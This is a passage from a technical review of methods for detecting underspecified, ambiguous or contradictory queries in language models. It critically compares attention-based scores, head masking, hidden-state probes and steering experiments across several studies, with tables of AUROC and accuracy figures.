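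| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.510 |
| RAUQ, attention to the previous token | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, attention to the input tokens | 0.722 |
| RAUQ, attention to all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

Attention to the context has an AUROC well above chance on this set, while every output-based score is close to chance. This doesn't show that attention is better at detecting contradictions, because every question in the set has a contradictory passage and there are no complete queries to compare them with. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates replies marked right from replies marked wrong. A perfect detector of contradictions would give every question the same high score and get an AUROC of 0.5. The 0.469 for semantic entropy therefore doesn't show that it fails to detect contradictions, since entropy could be high on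 all of these questions or low on all of them.

This is also why the result needn't conflict with the earlier finding that output uncertainty detects a deleted key phrase with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. That test compared intact passages with damaged ones, whereas the intrinsic sets compare good and bad replies to defective passages.

The gain from attention to the context is small too. Plain RAUQ, whose attention term covers only the previous token, reached 0.709, and averaging over the input raised this by 0.013. Hajji and colleagues also chose RAUQ's weighting parameter $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they used for testing.

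Answer length is a plausible explanation for much of the remaining advantage. As shown earlier, the input version of RAUQ can reduce to little more than token probability plus a term that grows with answer length. Hajji and colleagues attribute the near-identical results for input tokens and all earlier tokens to low attention values. Perplexity alone scored 0.504, so a large part of the rise to 0.722 could come from the length term. Plain RAUQ also depends on length. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a constant token probability of 0.9 and a constant attention weight of 0.3 on the previous token, uncertainty is 0.11 for a one-token answer and 1.03 for a five-token answer. If replies that flag the contradiction are shorter than replies that pick a side, RAUQ would separate them even if attention never changed.

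One chart from Hajji and colleagues comes closer to testing detection. It plots Mistral 7B's scores on a version of RAUQ that averages over attention heads, with the questions split into three groups. Answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions mostly had low scores, questions about invented entities had high scores, and unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions fell in between. Mistral still answered most of the unanswerable questions badly, with an average quality of 0.27 out of 1, compared with 0.86 for the answerable ones. This fits the idea that a model can detect that an answer is missing and still guess. But the score uses attention to the previous token, not to the passage, and Hajji and colleagues note that the groups separate less clearly within SQuAD 2.0 than across the datasets.

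Their overall results combine all the datasets into one pool. These are the AUROCs for each model:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Mean token entropy | RAUQ | RAUQ, all earlier tokens, averaged over heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.771 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.797 | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| Falcon 10B | 0.768 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.803 |
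| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.746 | 0.702 | 0.768 | 0.766 |

Attention has a slight advantage here, though semantic entropy was still better for deciding which of Mistral Nemo's and Gemma's answers to reject. Pooling also makes the scores hard to interpret. A score would get a good pooled AUROC if it were always high for invented entities, which models often get wrong, and always low for answerable questions, even if it couldn't rank the answers within either group.

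### Masking heads to find fragile answers

None of these comparisons tells us whether attention contains information that the output lacks. Two scores can have the same AUROC and catch the same errors, or have it and catch different ones. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, test this directly. (This is a different team from Kim, Song and Lim, who studied unanswerable questions about images.)

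Their method doesn't measure attention weights on the context. It switches heads off at random and checks whether the model's answer survives:

1. The model writes its answer in the normal way.
2. At a layer about 60 per cent of the way up, the method sets the output of each head to zero with a probability of 15 per cent. With 32 heads, this removes about five at a time.
3. It recomputes the probability of every token in the same answer, and repeats this with 40 random masks.
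4. It measures how much the 40 predictions disagree, gives less weight to disagreement between similar words such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and averages over the answer.

If $p_1$ to $p_{40}$ are the predictions for one token under the 40 masks, and $H$ is entropy, the disagreement for that token is

$$H\left(\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_{40}}{40}\right) - \frac{H(p_1) + \dots + H(p_{40})}{40}$$

If every mask gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.7 and "garden" 0.3, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the disagreement is zero. If 28 masks give "bedroom" a probability of 1 and the other 12 give "garden" a probability of 1, the average prediction is the same, but each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.88 bits. In the second case, the unmasked model could still give "bedroom" a high probability, which is why Kim and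 colleagues call such an answer confident but fragile.

The formula matches the between-version term in Hou and colleagues' decomposition, except that it uses masks instead of clarifications. This difference is a reason for caution about underspecified queries, because a mask changes the model rather than what the user asks. In Vashurin and colleagues' three-part version, disagreement between masked copies of a model would correspond most closely to the epistemic term, which was almost useless for detecting missing or ambiguous information. This is only an analogy, since masked copies aren't separately trained models, but it gives no reason to expect fragility to track underspecification specifically.

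Kim and colleagues compared the score with 17 others on four models. CoQA and SQuAD have questions about passages, BabiQA has short artificial stories about where people and things are, and TriviaQA has questions that the model must answer from memory. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the worst ones first. Each cell shows semantic entropy first and the masking score second:

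| Dataset | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.53 |
| SQuAD | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.83 |
| BabiQA | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

On questions with a context, masking scored higher in eight of the twelve cells, often by less than the margin of error. Its biggest lead, for Llama 2 on SQuAD, is misleading because more than a quarter of that model's answers there were blank, which distorts scores that depend on length. Plain perplexity also scored higher than masking there, at 0.73. The best version of the masking score was significantly better than the strongest competing score in three of the twelve cells and significantly worse in four.

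RAUQ, one of the rival methods, has a version based on token probability and one based on entropy, and the entropy version was usually better. Kim and colleagues conclude that RAUQ's performance comes from entropy, not attention. Comparing the entropy version with mean token entropy, which has no attention term, tests this more directly. The entropy version was ahead by 0.03 to 0.09 on CoQA and SQuAD, roughly level on TriviaQA, and behind by 0.01 to 0.14 on BabiQA. Attention may have helped on CoQA and SQuAD, though RAUQ's dependence on answer length could have produced the same gain.

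### What remains after output confidence

On CoQA, the masking score and token entropy have a rank correlation of about 0.9 across tokens, where 1 would mean that they put all tokens in the same order. Kim and colleagues therefore remove the part of the masking score that the output already explains. On one part of the data, they fit the masking score as a function of sequence probability and token entropy. On the rest, they subtract the fitted value from the actual score and test whether the remainder still ranks wrong answers above right ones. If the masking score only repeated information from the output, the remainder would have an AUROC of 0.5.

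| Dataset | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 0.589 | 0.603 |
| CoQA | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| SQuAD | 0.550 and 0.501 | 0.543 |
| TriviaQA | 0.495 | 0.511 |

SQuAD has two results for Qwen3 4B because Kim and colleagues drew the random masks twice, and only one draw gave a result better than chance. The CoQA result for Qwen3 8B can't be distinguished from chance either. All the other results on questions with a context can, so masking does seem to pick up something that sequence probability and entropy miss. However, adding the masking score to a predictor that already used both raised its AUROC by only 0.02 at most.

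The test also misses some redundancy. The adjustment appears to be linear, so if fragility rises nonlinearly with entropy, some information about entropy would remain after the subtraction. More importantly, the controls come from a single answer, so the test doesn't remove the information available from ten sampled answers, which are the stronger output-based alternative for a query with a missing premise.

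The practical benefit is concentrated among answers that the model gives with high confidence. Kim and colleagues took the more confident half of Qwen3 4B's answers and rejected half of those, either by the masking score or by token entropy. The table shows the error rate among the answers they kept:

| Dataset | Before rejecting any | Rejecting by masking | Rejecting by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
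| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

This left about 250 answers each for BabiQA and CoQA, so masking avoided roughly nine more errors than entropy on each dataset. Kim and colleagues chose BabiQA for this analysis because the masking score had its largest relative lead over sequence probability there. That choice probably exaggerates masking's advantage on BabiQA, so the CoQA result is the better guide.

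Adding the masking score to a single predictor trained on all answers, confident or not, made no clear difference to how many errors it let through. On BabiQA, masking and entropy each caught about the same number of errors that the other missed, so masking doesn't find a class of errors that entropy can't detect. Averaging the predictions over the 40 masks and taking the entropy gave almost the same ranking as ordinary entropy, so any benefit from masking must come from the disagreement between masks. On BabiQA with Llama 2, masking hardly changed the predictions. The average disagreement was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers, while sequence probability still detected errors with an AUROC of 0.75.

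In one type of BabiQA error, the model confidently answered "bedroom", but a minority of the masks changed its answer to the correct "garden". In the contradictory van problem, some masks might similarly change the answer from 40 to 48. That would be useful, because a model that always answers 40 has a semantic entropy of zero. But masks could also change the answer to a complete problem if the model nearly confused the two vans. To be a sign of the contradiction, fragility would have to be higher in contradictory problems than in equally difficult complete ones.

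### Questions answered from memory

The masking score was worse on TriviaQA, where it did no better than sequence probability and its remainder had no predictive value. Kim and colleagues expected this because they think attention heads route information from the context, while MLPs store most of the model's factual knowledge.

To check that the difference wasn't due to the dataset, Kim and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B on SQuAD again without the passages. Masking was 0.034 behind sequence probability with the passages (confidence interval −0.078 to 0.010) and 0.054 behind without them (−0.088 to −0.021). Only the second deficit was significant, but this is weaker support than they suggest, because the gap grew by only 0.02 and the two intervals mostly overlap.

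Answers from memory were at least as fragile as answers from a passage. For each dataset, Kim and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the most disagreement and switched off the four attention heads that mattered most to each token. This changed the predicted token in 57 per cent of cases on TriviaQA, compared with 36 per cent on CoQA and 19 per cent on SQuAD. But on TriviaQA, fragility no longer helped to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

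This could be a serious limitation for underspecified queries, because a model often fills a gap from memory. If it assumes a typical capacity for the van, the crucial number comes from its training rather than the prompt, which is where masking worked worst.

Removing the passages was also close to a test of missing information, since many SQuAD questions make little sense without their paragraph. Average answer quality fell from 0.867 to 0.109. Kim and colleagues measured how well each score predicted errors within each condition, but not whether the masking score rises when the passage is removed, or whether it rises more than semantic entropy does. That comparison would need a control for length, such as an irrelevant passage as long as the original.

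### Attention entropy and prediction entropy for each token

Attention entropy need not rise and fall with prediction entropy, the token entropy of the model's output. If the register and the plate both give the van's capacity as 40, a head may split its attention between the two while the model assigns nearly all its output probability to 40. A head can also put all its weight on "three quarters full" while the model's output probability is spread over many possible capacities.

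Attention entropy and output entropy appear to differ in practice. In TriviaQA answers, van Dijk found that attention diverged strongly from uniform for names and numbers, which means low attention entropy for a given length of text, and diverged little for punctuation and common function words. Roughly 70 per cent of the words with the most extreme values were names. Yet names and numbers are usually the hardest part of an answer to predict, and punctuation is among the easiest. If that held for these answers too, attention was most concentrated where the prediction was least certain. This is an inference from the types of word, because van Dijk didn't compare the two entropies directly.

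Kim and colleagues compared prediction entropy with a related quantity, how far a token's fragility depends on a few heads instead of many. The correlation was −0.04 on CoQA, 0.04 on SQuAD, 0.10 on BabiQA and −0.19 on TriviaQA. The pattern across heads is therefore nearly independent of the model's uncertainty about the next token, although the total amount of disagreement is related to it.

A useful signal has to predict the defect as well as be independent of prediction entropy, since even a random number would be uncorrelated with entropy. The correlations with fragility were weak, between −0.10 and 0.14.

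### Cost

An attention score can be useful without beating the output if it is cheaper. Hajji and colleagues say that their method reduces the cost by an order of magnitude compared with semantic entropy, because it needs one answer and not ten. Kim and colleagues measured actual running times, on one part of an H100 graphics processor. These are the median seconds per question for Qwen3 4B, including the time to write the answer:

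| Method | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, with its sequence probability | 4.14 | 0.75 |
| One answer and 40 masked passes | 6.35 | 2.48 |
| Semantic entropy from ten sampled answers | 8.73 | 2.16 |
| Ten sampled answers and 40 masked passes | 10.77 | 3.76 |

Masking took 27 per cent less time than semantic entropy on CoQA and 15 per cent more on SQuAD, where the prompts are shorter. The 40 passes need about 16 times as much computation as one ordinary scoring pass, even though the method computes the layers below the masked one only once. They are fast because the processor can run them together, and running them one after another on CoQA raised the scoring time from 2.21 to 5.17 seconds. Masking also gave steadier results when Kim and colleagues repeated the random steps. The ratio varied by 0.006 for the version that combines masks with samples and by 0.014 to 0.041 for the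 methods based on sampling.

Attention-based scores like RAUQ and van Dijk's take far less compute than sampling because they need only a single pass. But sequence probability and token entropy also need only a single pass, and they don't require the attention weights that fast implementations discard. Attention-based scores are therefore worth using only if they are more accurate. On CoQA with Qwen3 4B, the probability version of RAUQ had a rejection ratio of 0.37, below the 0.45 for sequence probability alone. Van Dijk's classifier also needs labelled answers, and the selected heads varied between datasets and models, so a new model would probably need new labels.

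The argument for using attention to save compute is stronger for ambiguous questions, because output scores that take little compute do badly on them. The best results on AmbigQA came from methods that write clarifications and answer each one, which in Vashurin and colleagues' set-up meant 50 answers per query from every answering model. An attention score that reached the same AUROC of about 0.67 in one pass over the prompt would be useful, and a system could use it to ask the user a question before the model had written any answer.

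## Whether the model uses what its internals register

A probe on the hidden vectors can detect information that the attention weights don't contain. On AmbigQA, such probes reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, well above the output-based scores. Other probing studies report much higher figures, though some of these probably reflect the length or wording of the prompts. Successful decoding also shows only the weakest grade of recognition.

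### Ambiguity in a single coordinate

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (not the team that selected heads for retrieval) report one of the highest accuracies in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025). They averaged a model's hidden vectors over all the tokens of a question and trained a logistic regression probe to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The questions came from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, whose answers depend on a time or place. On 1,000 test questions of each kind, the probes classified 91 to 97 per cent correctly.

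They then looked for the "neurons" responsible, meaning single coordinates of the hidden vector. Adding noise to one coordinate in Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, or to three in Llama 3.1 8B, sharply reduced the probe's accuracy. New probes that used only these coordinates were nearly as accurate as the full probes. The same coordinates mattered on both datasets. Accuracy levelled off before layer 5.

Question length could explain what looks like early and very compact recognition of ambiguity. The clear questions are rewrites of the ambiguous ones with details added. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?", which has ten words instead of eight. In many transformers, a few coordinates have a very large and nearly constant value at the first token and small values elsewhere. If such a coordinate is 300 at the first word and 0 at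 the others, its average is 37.5 for the ambiguous question and 30 for the clear one. The average is then a measure of length, which would work equally well on both datasets and could appear within the first few layers.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the small probes on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which are mostly clear, and the probes classified 89 to 99 per cent of them as clear. TriviaQA questions tend to be long and detailed, so a probe that detected only length would also pass this check. A better test would match the two groups for length, or read the coordinate at the last token instead of averaging. The probes that reached only 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA used the same Llama model. They may have scored lower because their task was harder, if they had to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones that people had naturally asked.

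### Missing information in problems and passages

The evidence for missing information is better controlled. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden vector of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. They used six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and six datasets. Two datasets have maths problems with and without enough information, two have questions whose passage may lack the answer, and two have questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it.

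Within a dataset, the average AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. The harder test is to train on one dataset and apply the probe unchanged to another:

| Trained and tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Two different sets of maths problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| Two different sets of passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, at the layer best for four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, at the layer best for all six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
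| Maths and MuSiQue passages, at the layer best for all six datasets | 0.17–0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.17 means the probe ranked the answerable query above the unanswerable one in 83 per cent of pairs. So a probe can transfer well between two sets of maths problems and still rank most pairs wrongly on passages. Whether one internal signal covers both kinds of missing information seems to depend on the model and the layer.

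Wording doesn't explain the results on maths and passages. Kamiński and colleagues trained a second classifier on word frequencies alone. Its AUROC was only 0.24 on one of the maths sets, where each defective problem is a light edit of a complete one, probably because the training data contained near-identical partners of many test problems with the opposite label. On the MuSiQue pairs, where one paragraph replaces a similar one, it scored 0.48. However, word-frequency classifiers usually ignore total length, so a length-only baseline would still be useful for the maths problems.

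Probes separated questions that nobody can answer from ordinary questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.995 on one dataset, but the word-frequency classifier also reached 0.94. The answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and read differently, so the probes' high score may partly reflect wording. When Kamiński and colleagues applied these probes to one of the maths sets, the AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.57.

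A simpler detector may transfer better to other datasets than a trained classifier. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, subtracted the average hidden vector for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They scored a new question by how far its vector points in that direction. Within a dataset, the F1 score was 84 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 82 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, slightly below the 87 and 88 per cent of a logistic regression. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by about 30 per cent with the regression and 7 per cent with the direction.

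The regression did transfer better than the direction to MuSiQue, by 8 to 12 per cent in F1. The direction also needed a new threshold on each dataset for its best results, and choosing one requires labelled examples. With the new threshold, its F1 stayed within about 3 per cent of the F1 of a direction extracted from that dataset. Directions extracted from passages worked less well on questions with false assumptions, where their F1 was 59 to 62 per cent even after the threshold was adjusted.

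Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. Lavi and colleagues reviewed 100 misclassified questions and judged that 26 were mislabelled. To agree perfectly with the dataset, a probe would have had to reproduce those mistakes.

### Missing information that arrives later

A query can start out incomplete and become complete as the user adds details. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals one condition per turn, and labelled each of the 1,661 turns by whether the model had enough information yet. The tasks were maths problems, short programs, and sentences written from data.

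Probes trained on single questions failed on multi-turn conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROC was 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models. In the first one or two layers it was 0.77 to 0.85, though part of that signal came from surface features. In 74 to 98 per cent of conversations, the probe classified the information as sufficient too early, by one to two turns on average.

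Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but so did a score based only on how far the conversation had progressed, because later turns are more likely to be complete. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns at the same position in their conversations, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and a word-frequency classifier on the user's messages reached 0.79. The hidden vectors contain the information, but the probe results give no evidence that the model computes anything beyond what the words in the messages already show.

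### Conflicting sources

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports probes that separate conflicting from consistent sources. For most of its six types of conflict, the probes' AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Conflicts over dates and over entities that share a name became decodable earliest, while those that require inference or involve misinformation became decodable later.

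GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence for some of the misinformation samples, so a probe on that type could partly be detecting GPT-5's style. This is less of a concern for conflicts between entities with the same name, which come from existing documents.

Detecting a conflict didn't lead the model to weigh the sources evenly. The researchers estimated each source's contribution to a summary by measuring how much less probable the summary became when that source was removed. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of documents about entities with the same name, the first source accounted for 69 per cent of the total contribution. An even split would give it about a third, since these samples average three sources. When the sources were shuffled, whichever came first still dominated.

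### How much the context helps to predict the question

Probes need labels. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, propose an internal measure that does not. (This is a third Kim team, separate from the ones that masked attention heads and objects in images.) Their measure, layer-wise usable information, is how much the context helps the model predict the words of the question:

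$$\mathcal{L}I = \sum_{\ell}\left[H_\ell(Q) - H_\ell(Q \mid C)\right]$$

Here $H_\ell(Q \mid C)$ is the average surprisal of the question's tokens after context $C$, and $H_\ell(Q)$ is the same without the context. To get a prediction from a middle layer $\ell$, the method passes that layer's vectors directly to the model's output step. If the average surprisal at one layer is 6 bits without the context and 4 bits with it, that layer contributes 2 bits to the total. A low total suggests that the context doesn't contain the information needed to answer the question.

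Kim and colleagues report that the measure detected unanswerable questions better than semantic entropy on three datasets. It requires only 1 to 16 per cent more computation than one pass over the prompt, because the extra pass covers just the question. Its classification accuracy was 75 to 76 per cent on SQuAD but only 56 to 57 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On 100 questions from QuAC, a dataset of conversations about passages, the average score with the prompt "Is this question answerable?" was 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones.

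One of the comparisons is also weaker than it appears. On SQuAD, an earlier probe applied to the first layer scored 26 per cent, against 75 per cent for the new measure. The task is yes-or-no, so reversing every prediction would raise the probe's score to 74 per cent. On Natural Questions, the same reversal would raise its score from 17 per cent to 83, well above the new measure's 56.

The measure probably depends heavily on whether the passage and the question share a topic. "How many crates did it carry?" is easy to predict after a text about vans and crates, whether or not the text gives the morning van's capacity. The measure would therefore be a poor way to detect a missing figure, unless the sentence giving that figure also made the question's wording much more predictable.

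### Steering a model towards abstention

To learn whether a model uses a signal, a researcher has to change it. Lavi and colleagues added their direction to the hidden vector just before the model began its reply, or subtracted it, and counted how often the model abstained. If $h$ is the hidden vector and $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\hat{v}$$

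These are the average abstention rates at the two extremes:

| Change | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added ($\alpha = 2$) | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Direction subtracted ($\alpha = -2$) | 19.4% | 2.0% |

At this strength, the direction makes the model abstain in general. The model abstained on nearly all the answerable questions too, so the 96.8 per cent does not show that the direction helps it recognise unanswerable ones. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, so the direction could represent a tendency to write that word rather than the fact that information is missing.

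The selection procedure makes this more likely. Lavi and colleagues computed a direction for every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable". Because they chose the direction for this effect and measured abstention rates on the same validation set, the rates were bound to be high.

Subtracting the direction is more informative. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell to 19.4 per cent, which suggests that the model normally relies on something along this direction when it abstains. Abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions still differed by 17 points, so either the model has other information about answerability or the subtraction didn't remove all of this signal. A sharper test would shift the model's internal representation of each answerable question by the average natural difference between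 the two groups, then check whether the model abstains about as often as it does on unanswerable questions.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly. Changing only the one or three selected coordinates made the models abstain on 12 to 52 per cent of these questions, and changing the whole vector made them abstain on 54 to 93 per cent. Reversing the change made the models answer 17 to 56 per cent of the ambiguous questions on which they had abstained.

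The researchers built the steering direction by contrasting ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear ones it had answered. The direction therefore combines ambiguity with abstention, and the results can't separate the two. To check for side effects, they tested how often the small probe mistook clear questions for ambiguous ones, since the system would steer only when the probe fired. That test doesn't show whether steering would make the model abstain on clear questions as readily as on ambiguous ones, as it did in the experiment on passages. A comparison with equally large changes to other coordinates would also help, especially if the selected coordinates have unusually large values.

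In a steering experiment on conflicting sources, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* compares the hidden vector for all the sources together with the average of the vectors for each source alone, then pushes the model towards that average. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 19.5 to 38.7 per cent on conflicts over dates and from 24.8 to 37.0 per cent on conflicts that require inference. The larger GPT-OSS 20B gained less than one percentage point on dates and ten on inference.

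This is good evidence that the preference for the first source affects the answers. It doesn't show that the model uses its internal signal of conflict, because the researchers didn't steer along the direction that separates conflicting from consistent sources. A model could answer better after this change without registering the conflict any more strongly.

### Switching off heads when examples disagree

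Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, intervened on attention heads. They gave models several worked examples of an unknown rule, such as an arithmetic operation hidden behind a symbol, and made one example follow a different rule. They counted the rule shared by the other examples as correct.

A single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the minority rule in 81 per cent of cases for Qwen3 4B and 71 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B.

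Probes found both rules in the early to middle layers. Jiao and colleagues also read a prediction from each layer by sending its vectors to the output step. Both rules' probabilities stayed low until the late layers, then rose together. At the last layer they show, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 without the bad example. With it, the correct rule had 0.39 and the minority rule 0.22. The model had evidently picked up both rules, but it still didn't disregard the bad example.

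They then looked for two kinds of head. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in earlier layers, attend heavily to a particular example and change their output a lot when that example is bad. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, lose the most support for the correct rule. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on arithmetic rules, in the presence of a bad example, after masking eight heads of each kind:

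| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of over 10 per cent comes from the 11.1 per cent here and from 10.3 per cent with five heads masked in the smallest model. These are the two largest of 24 results, and both are relative gains. If accuracy was 50 per cent, an 11.1 per cent gain would raise it to about 55.6 per cent. For Llama 3.2 3B, masking five vulnerability heads instead of eight made no difference.

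Still, the comparison with random heads is convincing, since masking random heads consistently made the answers worse. The selected heads do help the bad example mislead the model. They aren't a mechanism that detects the disagreement and uses it, because removing such a mechanism should make the answers worse, and removing these heads made them better. The contradictory van problem also has no majority to follow, so the right response there would be to point out the conflict, which the model wasn't asked to do in this experiment.

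Van Dijk removed up to 50 of the most predictive heads from the classifier's input, with almost no effect. These findings do not conflict with the results above, because the model had already written its answers with those heads working. Van Dijk therefore did not test whether the heads helped to cause the answers.

### Whether attention weights explain an answer

A dispute from 2019 bears on how much anyone can conclude from attention weights alone. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers and question-answering models that were mostly recurrent networks, an older design. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction. For many inputs, they could also find very different attention weights that produced almost the same prediction, so neither set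 of weights could be called the reason for it.

The softmax formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the register and the plate on the door both list 40 crates for the morning van, and both figures have the same value vector $v$. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the register and 0.1 on the plate outputs $0.9v + 0.1v = v$, and so does a head with those weights swapped. A map of the first head seems to show that the model relied on the register, and a map of the second that it relied on the plate, even though both heads have the same output.

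Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each input, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a model computes its weights from learned parameters, so a fair alternative would be another trained model that consistently produces such weights. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. On some of the datasets, they found that models with attention fixed to be equal across the input performed about as well as normal ones. Those tasks didn't need attention, so they are a poor test of what it explains.

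Both sides have a point for underspecified queries. The reply defends attention as one possible account of how a trained model reached its answer, but knowing which tokens the model drew on isn't yet evidence that it registered a defect in the query. The first argument also seems to carry over partly to transformers. Jiao and colleagues measured how much each head attended to an example and how much that head's output changed when the example was bad, and found only a weak relationship between the two. Attention alone didn't identify their vulnerability heads, so they had to multiply the two measures.

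### Attending to the right tool and calling another

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) gives the clearest case of models attending to the right option but failing to choose it. It studies language models acting as agents, which often receive a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and have to call the one that fits the user's request. Of 900 such tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, the models got 198 wrong. In 80 per cent of these failures, the correct tool's description received more attention than any other tool's. A tool chosen at random would have been the correct one 21 per cent of the time.

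Each of these requests has a correct tool, so none is underspecified. But the result still matters for any detector that treats attention to the relevant text as a sign that the model has taken it into account. Bae and colleagues' attention maps for false statements about capitals had already suggested the same problem.

The correct tool's lead in attention can be small. On a simpler test with artificial tasks, its share exceeded the average for the other tools by only 0.03 to 0.04. Much of the remaining attention presumably went to the user's request, the model's own words and the attention sink.

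Chen then tried several ways to repair the failures:

| Change | Failures repaired | Correct calls broken |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly increase attention to the correct tool | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| Steer the hidden vector towards the correct tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| Raise the output score of the correct tool's name | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Increase attention to its description but not its name | 43.9% | 38.7% |
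| List the correct tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| List the correct tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |

Chen concludes that the model registers the correct tool but fails to choose it, and that the dispute over whether attention explains a model's output doesn't apply because the experiment changes attention directly. The experiment does show that attention can affect the choice. When Chen varied the strength of the change in another set of tasks, the probability of choosing the correct tool rose from 0.18 to 0.90, and increasing attention to a wrong tool made that probability fall sharply.

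But the change added 8 to the tool's scores before the softmax in every head and layer, which multiplies the tool's weight relative to everything else by $e^8$ (about 2,981). A tool with 5 per cent of the attention would get over 99 per cent. If a model picks a tool when it can attend to almost nothing else, that doesn't show that a normal lead of a few hundredths explains its normal choices. The researcher also had to know the correct tool in order to boost it, so the first three repairs consisted partly of giving the model the answer. When the boost left out the tool's name, it broke more than a third of the correct calls.

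A version that doesn't need the answer lets the attention weights choose the tool when they favour one clearly enough. This raised accuracy in naming the tool by 11.9 percentage points on the leaderboard tasks and 14.9 on a second benchmark. So attention contained information that the model's choice had not used, at least in Chen's set-up, where the model had to pick from a fixed list. Under the leaderboard's official scoring, this set-up was no better than letting the model write its tool call freely.

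Chen also tested attention and a probe on the same tasks, which the studies of ambiguous and unanswerable queries above did not do. Chen used each to predict whether the model would call the right tool. On artificial tasks, the probe was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.92 for one model and 0.98 against 0.57 for another. On the leaderboard tasks, attention did better for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (0.90 against 0.74), and the probe did better for one with 7 billion (0.86 against 0.82).

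The comparison favours attention in two ways. First, the attention score came from tokens the model had already written, including the name of the tool it chose, while the probe used only the prompt. In a separate test, computing the attention score at the last prompt token instead lowered its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.60. Second, the score is the gap between the correct tool and the others, so computing it requires knowing the correct tool. Zhou and colleagues' attention score also came from generated text, but it didn't require knowing the right answer.

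### Judging a query unclear and asking about it

The last step is for the model to tell the user that the query is underspecified. Su and Cardie's work suggests that it often doesn't, even when it would call the input ambiguous if asked. Retrieved passages could make a clarifying question even less likely, because a passage that covers one reading gives the model material for an answer.

The size of such a gap depends on how good the judgements are. When Chen, Liu and colleagues asked models directly about AmbigQA questions, the models' judgements were little or no better than chance. When judgements are that poor, a failure to ask a clarifying question is not evidence that the model has hidden knowledge.

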